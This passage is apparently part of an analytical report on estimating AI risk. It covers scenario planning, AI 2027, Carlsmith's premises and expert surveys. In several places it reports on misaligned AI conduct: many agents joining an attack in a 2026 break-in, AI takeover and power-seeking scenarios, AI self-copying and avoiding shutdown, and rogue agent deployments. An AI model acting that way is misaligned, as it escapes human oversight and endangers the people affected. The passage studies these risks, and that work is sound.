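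The developers had therefore listed most elements of the break-in but had not combined them, and they gave the most relevant ones a low or middling priority. They expressed that priority as thresholds, categories and words, so there is no stated probability to compare with the event. A rough estimate was possible. If agents cause 50 small incidents a year and each has an independent 1% chance of turning into a serious break-in, the chance of at least one serious break-in is about 40% a year. The 1% is invented, but writing it down would have given an analyst a reason to study the small incidents and check whether it was too low.

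OpenAI's definition of severe harm may have made such an estimate seem unnecessary. The framework is mainly meant to prevent disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the break-in was far smaller. But smaller events show how safeguards fail, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did before the Three Mile Island accident. OpenAI may also have overlooked the risk of the test setting, because developers use tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

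The break-in also shows that an attack rate for single agents can be misleading when agents can communicate. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 47,000 led to a real attack. Among OpenAI's agents in July, more than half took part. The models and tasks differed, but the July agents also had more opportunity to communicate, so once one had discovered something useful, hundreds of others could use it. A developer who multiplied the rate for a single agent by 1,200 would have expected almost no attacks. The 1975 reactor study had a similar weakness in its treatment of shared causes of failure.

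### Testing a threat list

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026 and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report presents three broad threat models and makes its argument about misalignment more formal. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divides the risk into parts and expresses each as a product:

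expected harm = probability × harm if it happens × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is close to the expected-loss calculation, although the company still gives the results in words. Its separate arguments supported a rating of very low risk, but it chose "low" because it was uncertain about them. That is sensible for the same reason that averaging over its uncertain probability moved threat C to the top of the ranking.

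One of Anthropic's supporting claims is that its threat modeling is sufficient, and Mowshowitz disagrees. A company that lists eight dangers and then builds defenses against those eight learns little about how it would handle a ninth. Success against the eight would be good evidence only if the company had built its defenses without knowing about them, just as an exam measures a student's knowledge only if the student hasn't seen the questions beforehand.

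Developers could test their own lists the same way. METR wants them to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. A developer could freeze its threat list each January, have outsiders compare it with the incidents of the following year, and record how many incidents fit an entry and what priority those entries had. Most of the incidents would be small, so a good result would not prove that the list covers catastrophes, but the test could still reveal flaws in the list before a catastrophe happened.

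## Narrative scenarios: climate pathways and AI 2027

AI developers had listed most elements of the July 2026 break-in without combining them. Writers of narrative scenarios combine such elements into a story where one event leads to the next. Some, such as oil planners and climate scientists, write several contrasting stories without probabilities. Others write one detailed story with dates, and *AI 2027* is the best-known of these about AI.

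### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, stopped relying on a single forecast. They first separated events that were already bound to happen from those that were still open. Wack compared the first kind to a flood on the Ganges, which anyone can predict a few days ahead after heavy rain upstream. For the open questions, they wrote a few contrasting futures. They gave no probabilities because they wanted managers to think through each future instead of planning for the most likely one.

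In some of the 1972 scenarios, oil-exporting countries limited production and the price rose sharply. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack later wrote that Shell adapted faster than its rivals, for example by upgrading its refineries instead of adding capacity.

The evidence that the scenarios helped Shell is weak. It comes mainly from Wack and the company's other planners, and Wack's best-known account appeared in 1985. It covers one company and one shock, and Shell differed from its rivals in other ways. The planners clearly described a shortage before it happened, but nobody can say how much money that saved.

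Wack was also less neutral about likelihood than one would expect from the method. He told managers that the comfortable future, in which cheap oil kept flowing, required three miracles at once. In effect, he was giving that future a low probability, and this may have influenced managers as much as the stories did.

### Forty emissions scenarios without odds

Climate research is a better test of leaving probabilities out, because thousands of people used the same scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, with different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC called them equally sound and gave none a probability. In 2001 it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

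The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers would have to estimate the probabilities themselves, and would do it worse than the experts. The range alone allows very different estimates. The chance of more than 5°C is 18% if every temperature in the range is equally likely, but about 7% if the middle is most likely and the chances fall steadily to zero at both ends.

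Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that such odds would be spurious. Scientists can estimate a physical quantity by measuring it repeatedly, but future emissions depend on choices that people have not made yet, some of which will be responses to the scenarios themselves.

Schneider was right about how readers behave. Within months, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper had treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Grübler and Nakicenovic had a good point about governments negotiating emissions cuts. Those governments are choosing among the scenarios, so they shouldn't treat their own decision as a matter of chance. But a town deciding how high to build a seawall can't noticeably change global emissions, so it needs some idea of how likely each level of emissions is.

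### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

Climate scientists later replaced the 2000 scenarios with four "representative concentration pathways", again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square meter of extra heating it produces by 2100. It assumes rapid population growth, slow technical progress and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. Its designers called it a business-as-usual case, meaning one without climate policy, but also placed it near the top of the range in earlier research.

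Many researchers and journalists dropped the second half of that description. RCP8.5 was convenient because climate modelers ran it and a middle pathway first, and because its strong warming is easy to distinguish from natural variation. Researchers comparing action with inaction often used it to represent inaction. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, and they thought about 3°C was more likely under the policies of the time.

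Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year by showing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway's total. But the four pathways had barely separated by 2020, so the match is weak evidence about emissions in 2100.

People came to treat RCP8.5 as the most likely future out of habit, though no panel ever decided that it was. A study that uses it as the baseline will overstate what a given policy can prevent. Even a rough published probability, such as 5% or 10%, would have made this mistake easier to avoid.

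### Writing AI 2027

The nonprofit AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, took the opposite approach. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story with two endings. In early 2027, AI systems at a fictional company called OpenBrain come close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading model. AI then takes over AI research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every mental task. When signs appear that the AI has goals of its own, a committee votes on whether to slow down. If the company races on, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. If the company slows down, it uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, and humanity survives.

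The writers drafted AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Eli Lifland and his co-writers wrote AI 2027's race ending first and considered it more likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had also tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but couldn't find a version that seemed realistic because the political assumptions were too demanding. A list of threats would not have revealed this difficulty, though the difficulty may reflect the writers' assumptions as much as it reflects the world.

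Lifland also described a problem with writing down the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is about 67%. A story made only of best guesses would be too uneventful, so the writers included some surprises, each unlikely in that exact form.

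### Which parts came from forecasts

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements, which contributed to the story in different ways. The writers estimated the growth of computing power early and used the results directly in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalls giving it perhaps 10% or 20%. They finished the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, late in the project. These forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland told AXRP that they mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the story to another year would have taken too much work.

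Kokotajlo's median for the start of the takeoff, the date he thought it equally likely to come before or after, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and "because it would be annoying to change".

The other forecasters expected a longer wait. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding of its best engineer much faster and more cheaply. This happens in March 2027 in the story. Their overall forecasts, and those of three forecasters from the company FutureSearch, were:

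| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The team did not publish a probability for the whole story. Versions of its model from May 2025 gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. If the date has a 30% chance of being right and the AI's goals a 15% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is less than 5%. Added detail misled the forecasters in Istanbul, so readers may easily overlook this.

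### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from a computational physicist who checked the model's code. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the time horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and the model assumed that it doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this pace would hold, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down.

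If each doubling is 10% faster, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about ten working years, which is about 16 doublings away. Steady doublings would reach that in spring 2031, and accelerating doublings in spring 2028. The full model also allows for AI speeding up research, which brings both dates forward. The critic showed that a different accelerating curve fitted the 11 data points about equally well but gave a time horizon of only a few months in 2030.

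The critic also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. In the model's second version, the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, although it appeared to start from a curve fitted to test scores. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a separate coding error that had moved the median forecast about nine months earlier.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid the critic $500. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI better than people at every task would have no limit on its time horizon, so growth must eventually speed up. They also argued that nobody can forecast such a development without judgment, and that no better model existed. This is a reasonable defense of using judgment, but readers could easily have thought the dates came from data. The authors added a disclaimer about this in December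 2025.

Later data partly support the authors. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland reports that AI's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches superhuman coding in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph.

### How the predictions have held up

Because the story contains dates and amounts, people can check it. The project published its own assessments in February and August 2026:

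| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among top US companies |
| China's delay behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
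| China combines its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Overall, the project judged that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which did not grow in the survey the project had chosen to measure it.

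The authors graded their own predictions, and a single figure for pace assumes that the same events are happening at a different speed. Some of the predictions were wrong about what would happen. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can pause because it has a lead. A company whose nearest rival is two months behind has much less room to pause, even if the forecast of AI's abilities is perfect.

The authors have revised their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, moved from 2028 at publication to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

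The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the probability that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

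Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance. The original date now looks much better than it did in January, but their replacement model looks worse. This doesn't resolve the physicist's objections, because a forecast can be right about the year for reasons its model didn't capture.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the evidence again doesn't support everything *AI 2027* claims. Faster research at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but it does not show that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every other field, where a lack of data might hold them back. METR's report doesn't test *AI 2027*'s position on that step.

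### What readers took from it

The website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked about a possible pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too. In the race ending, the same reasoning leads to disaster. The interview shows that the story reached a senior policymaker, but not that it changed his mind or any policy. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) more explicitly recommend that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

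Many readers also took 2027 for a firm prediction. The scenario's title contained only that year, although AI Futures Project had published its uncertainty about the date. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new estimate for autonomous coding, the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that reports like this compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The two can differ widely. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a slightly smaller chance in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen later.

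### Ten endings without odds

During the same period, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progresses quickly or gradually and whether one developer or many control it. In the Plateau scenario, for example, developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. It ends either in a calm period of useful, modest tools or in a wave of cyber attacks using freely available models.

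CFG used a more systematic method than *AI 2027*. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether countries sign a safety agreement. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories using comments from 20 experts. They decided against giving each story a likelihood because they wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously.

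The choice of scenarios still affects how likely events appear. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models, which anyone can download, don't lead to large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more for policy. It said the omitted futures were not unlikely. A reader who sees these models lead to misuse in every scenario that includes them may reasonably conclude that misuse is nearly certain.

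Leaving out the odds also concealed which scenarios were extreme. CFG estimated how AI would score in each scenario on a test of AI research skills. The report's layout presents Take-off, the fastest scenario, as one of five equal possibilities, but its score for the end of 2025 was about the same as the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus.

The two projects are also not independent, so a policymaker who reads both does not get two fully separate opinions. CFG used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for most of its estimates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts.

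### One story or several?

Suppose an agency can fund one of two plans. The first prevents 10 units of harm if AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, and none otherwise. The second prevents 4 units in any case. The first is better on average if the chance of such AI is above 40%. An official persuaded by a single vivid story about such AI will choose the first plan. One who reads ten endings, finds such AI in two of them and treats that as a 20% chance will choose the second. If the true chance is 30%, the first official's choice prevents 1 unit less harm on average than the other plan would. If it is 60%, the second official's choice prevents 2 units less. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, gave a range of 35% to 65% in November. That range includes the 40% cutoff, so even they might disagree about which plan to fund.

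A single story probably misdirects effort more at first, because it draws attention to one date and one chain of events. But its errors are easier to find. *AI 2027* had been graded twice by its own authors within 17 months, and critics could identify the assumption they disputed. CFG's set is harder to prove wrong, since almost anything that happens will resemble one of the endings. The misuse of RCP8.5 lasted for most of a decade, partly because no stated probability contradicted it. This comparison is tentative, since nobody has measured how either kind of scenario changed organizations' spending.

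CFG could keep its ten endings and ask its experts to divide 100 points among them and an eleventh option, "none of these". A fixed total would prevent the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%, as they did in Tetlock's Canadian exercise. The experts should estimate the overall probability of fast progress before they read the stories.

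## Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

Neither *AI 2027* nor CFG's ten endings includes an overall probability of AI catastrophe. Other researchers have estimated one, either by dividing the catastrophe into steps or by asking panels of experts and forecasters. The estimates range from about one in 5 million to more than three in four.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed six premises and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true:

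| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of it seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
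| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the final estimate a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises and treating the last as certain raises the estimate to 13%, while subtracting ten points from each of the first five lowers it to just under 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise deserves 40% or 50%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

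Developers now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two premises seem much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe. But the others might need to change too, since AI that arrives decades before 2070 leaves less time to make it safe.

Twelve outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report published their own estimates, with a median of about 3%. The table shows the estimates of four reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*. The columns follow the order of the premises.

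| Person | AI by 2070 | Incentives | Safety is hard | $1 trillion of damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

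The columns are more useful than the totals because they show where people disagree. These five differ by less than a factor of three on when AI will arrive, but by a factor of 750 on whether making it safe will be much harder. Research that settled the second question would reduce their disagreement far more. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains part of his position. The argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful, and he thinks none of the leading defenses establishes a version that strong.

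Thorstad's overall estimate is only as reliable as his reasoning. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows how to allow for the chance that an argument is unsound. If A means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone accepts Thorstad's argument but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, in which case they would agree with Carlsmith's 5%. Their overall estimate would be about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's, and nearly all of it would come from the chance that the argument is wrong. A very low estimate for something nobody has observed therefore mostly reflects how confident the estimator is in an argument.

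### The multiple stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% because he was worried about an error that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple stage fallacy.

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. His chance of passing the other two was 25% by Silver's estimates and 74% on prediction markets.

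Yudkowsky gave three reasons why splitting an event into stages can make it look too unlikely. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the early ones have already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a disaster requires five failures, and society is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each failure has a 90% chance in a careless society and a 10% chance in a careful one, so the average is 50%. Multiplying five 50% chances gives about 3%, but the true probability is about 30%, because a careless society will probably make all five mistakes. The correct method is to raise the probability after each failure. Once the first has happened,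 society is probably careless, so the chance of the second is 82%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He noted that multiplying the probabilities of *n* uncertain steps tends to give an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares suspected that it came largely from the form of the argument. Soares had reached 77% by multiplying three steps, and when he tested himself by using all six, he got 69%.

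Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, which gave about 5% too. This counts only slightly against the objection, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. In his reply to Soares, he said that some outcomes are unlikely because they really do require many things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery. He thought that if one cause drives several steps, it should be a separate premise. He also conceded that his fifth premise might deserve a higher probability, since a world that had already suffered $1 trillion of damage might be one where AI takes over completely.

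Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, by estimating the share that completes each step, and it works better than guessing the total. Kaufman also noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of failure, one of them Kaufman's own estimate for reviving frozen bodies. But a business can count how many people complete each step, and there are no comparable counts for the premises in Carlsmith's argument.

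Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct by definition, and the errors come from the numbers people put in. Yudkowsky, quoted in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, therefore goes too far in calling the method "a doomed methodology". Carlsmith's steps are a good way to find out what two people disagree about, but the product of the steps' probabilities deserves little trust unless the author has looked for causes that the steps share.

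### Many routes to disaster

Soares also objected that Carlsmith treated disaster as the outcome that needs several things to happen, so survival needed only one of them to fail. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needs several things to happen. To illustrate, he supposed that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster.

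The choice of which outcome gets the list of requirements can therefore decide the answer. Writing both lists and adding the two probabilities is a simple way to check for this. Carlsmith's 5% for disaster and the illustrative 22.5% for survival add up to 27.5%, which leaves 72.5% assigned to neither outcome. Anyone who found such a gap in their own estimates would know that at least one was far too low.

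Some people argue instead that disaster is likely because there are many separate routes to it, such as a power-seeking AI, an engineered virus, or a war that AI starts by mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that this kind of argument has the opposite bias. Suppose there are 20 independent routes, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 18%. Someone who thinks 3% sounds more reasonable for each will get 46%, or 60% if they add the numbers. The experts in Tetlock's Canadian exercise similarly inflated their totals when they imagined more paths.

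Arguments that safety needs many things to go right may also commit the multiple stage fallacy. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI can no longer be corrected, and that people can't solve all the resulting problems on the first try. If each solution had an independent 90% chance of working, there would be only an 8% chance that all 24 worked. The optimist asks whether this is the same fallacy again, and it could be, because a training method that solves one problem may well solve others.

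### A tournament and an argument

Researchers can also ask many people for their estimates and let them debate, instead of building an argument. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran a persuasion tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

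The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. Both groups underestimated AI progress on questions that could soon be checked. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, but predicting a test score is quite different from predicting what powerful AI will do.

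FRI then tried a more intensive debate, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was initially 25%, 250 times the skeptics' 0.1%. After eight weeks the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the skeptics' had risen to 0.12%, which still differed by a factor of about 170.

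The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was independent evaluators finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about a twentieth of the gap between their estimates. In early 2026, METR concluded that agents could start small rogue deployments but not protect them from a shutdown, which falls between a yes and a no.

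The groups were closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, so much of the dispute was about how soon such harm might happen. According to Lohn, the skeptics felt that sweeping changes tend to be slow and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group trusted such arguments more and gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species had driven others extinct.

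A funder who wants to average the two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, has to choose between two kinds of mean, and the data don't show which is right. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. The geometric mean, which Tversky and Kahneman used to average forecasters' estimates in Istanbul, is about 1.5%.

### Slow and rapid progress

FRI now surveys a standing group of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for two levels of progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at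 both mental and physical tasks. Their median forecasts of a catastrophe related to AI were:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are more useful than a single forecast because readers can combine them with their own view of how fast AI will progress. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and the slow one 60% gets a 5.2% probability of catastrophe by 2100. If AI's abilities keep improving, the reader can change the 40% without a new survey.

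The fivefold difference is a judgment, and it does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries. Optimists on the panel expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A deliberate slowdown might work partly by giving governments more time to act.

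The survey also helps to compare AI with other dangers. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. An organization that works on several global threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, could therefore set very different priorities depending on how fast it expects AI to improve.

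Superforecasters and experts agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked in a lower group, although biological and chemical weapons are at the top of most developers' lists. Both rankings could be right, because the threat most likely to kill 50 people may not be the one most likely to kill millions.

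### Twenty-four risks above 5%

The questions in the tournament and LEAP were mostly about AI as a whole, so the answers don't show which AI threat to work on. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about individual risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation with anonymous answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, although each rated severity only in areas they claimed to know. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

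These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that nobody takes new measures against them:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
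| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They gave all 24 more than a 5% chance even if organizations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures.

These probabilities are higher than LEAP's, but they are for much smaller disasters. Harm counts as catastrophic here if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does civilization-scale intangible damage, for example to democracy. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people, whereas LEAP's experts considered the death of one in ten.

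The Delphi panel's numbers still seem too high. If 18 risks have at least a 10% chance each and the other six at least 5%, the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic by 2030 is at least 2.1. This is true however closely the risks are related, although one disaster might count under several headings. LEAP's medians imply a lower risk. Experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it happened, a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 from any AI risk, which is less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The comparison is rough, because the Delphi figures include gradual and intangible harm and are averages, which a few very worried experts can raise.

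The method may have contributed, because people who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in each, just as readers of fault trees gave more weight to a branch once it had been split in two. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and rate only their own specialties, may be unusually worried. They say the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet they also make an argument about absolute risk, that a 10% chance would be intolerable under many safety standards.

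The study's ranking separates the top categories from the bottom ones better than it separates adjacent ones. The top five have average severities from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and their intervals overlap heavily. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but don't account for errors the experts share. The definitions of the top two categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both. A funder could reasonably use the results to move a team from a risk near 5% to one near 20%, but not from weapons to dangerous capabilities.

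To make that choice, the funder would need to know what a team could achieve. The experts thought that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competition, 9 for weapons and cyber attacks, and 8 for misaligned AI. That would leave the chance at 7% for competition and 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyber attacks. These reductions resemble the loss-averted column for threats A, B and C, but they don't include the costs of the measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

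### Too unreliable for policy?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They wrote that a good probability estimate comes from either past cases, as with asteroid strikes, or a well-tested theory. Neither exists for AI extinction, so forecasters can only give their own judgment. A forecaster's record on elections and wars doesn't show skill at this question, and there is no feasible way to test whether 1% or 0.01% is the better estimate. They added that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number from a survey doesn't meet this requirement.

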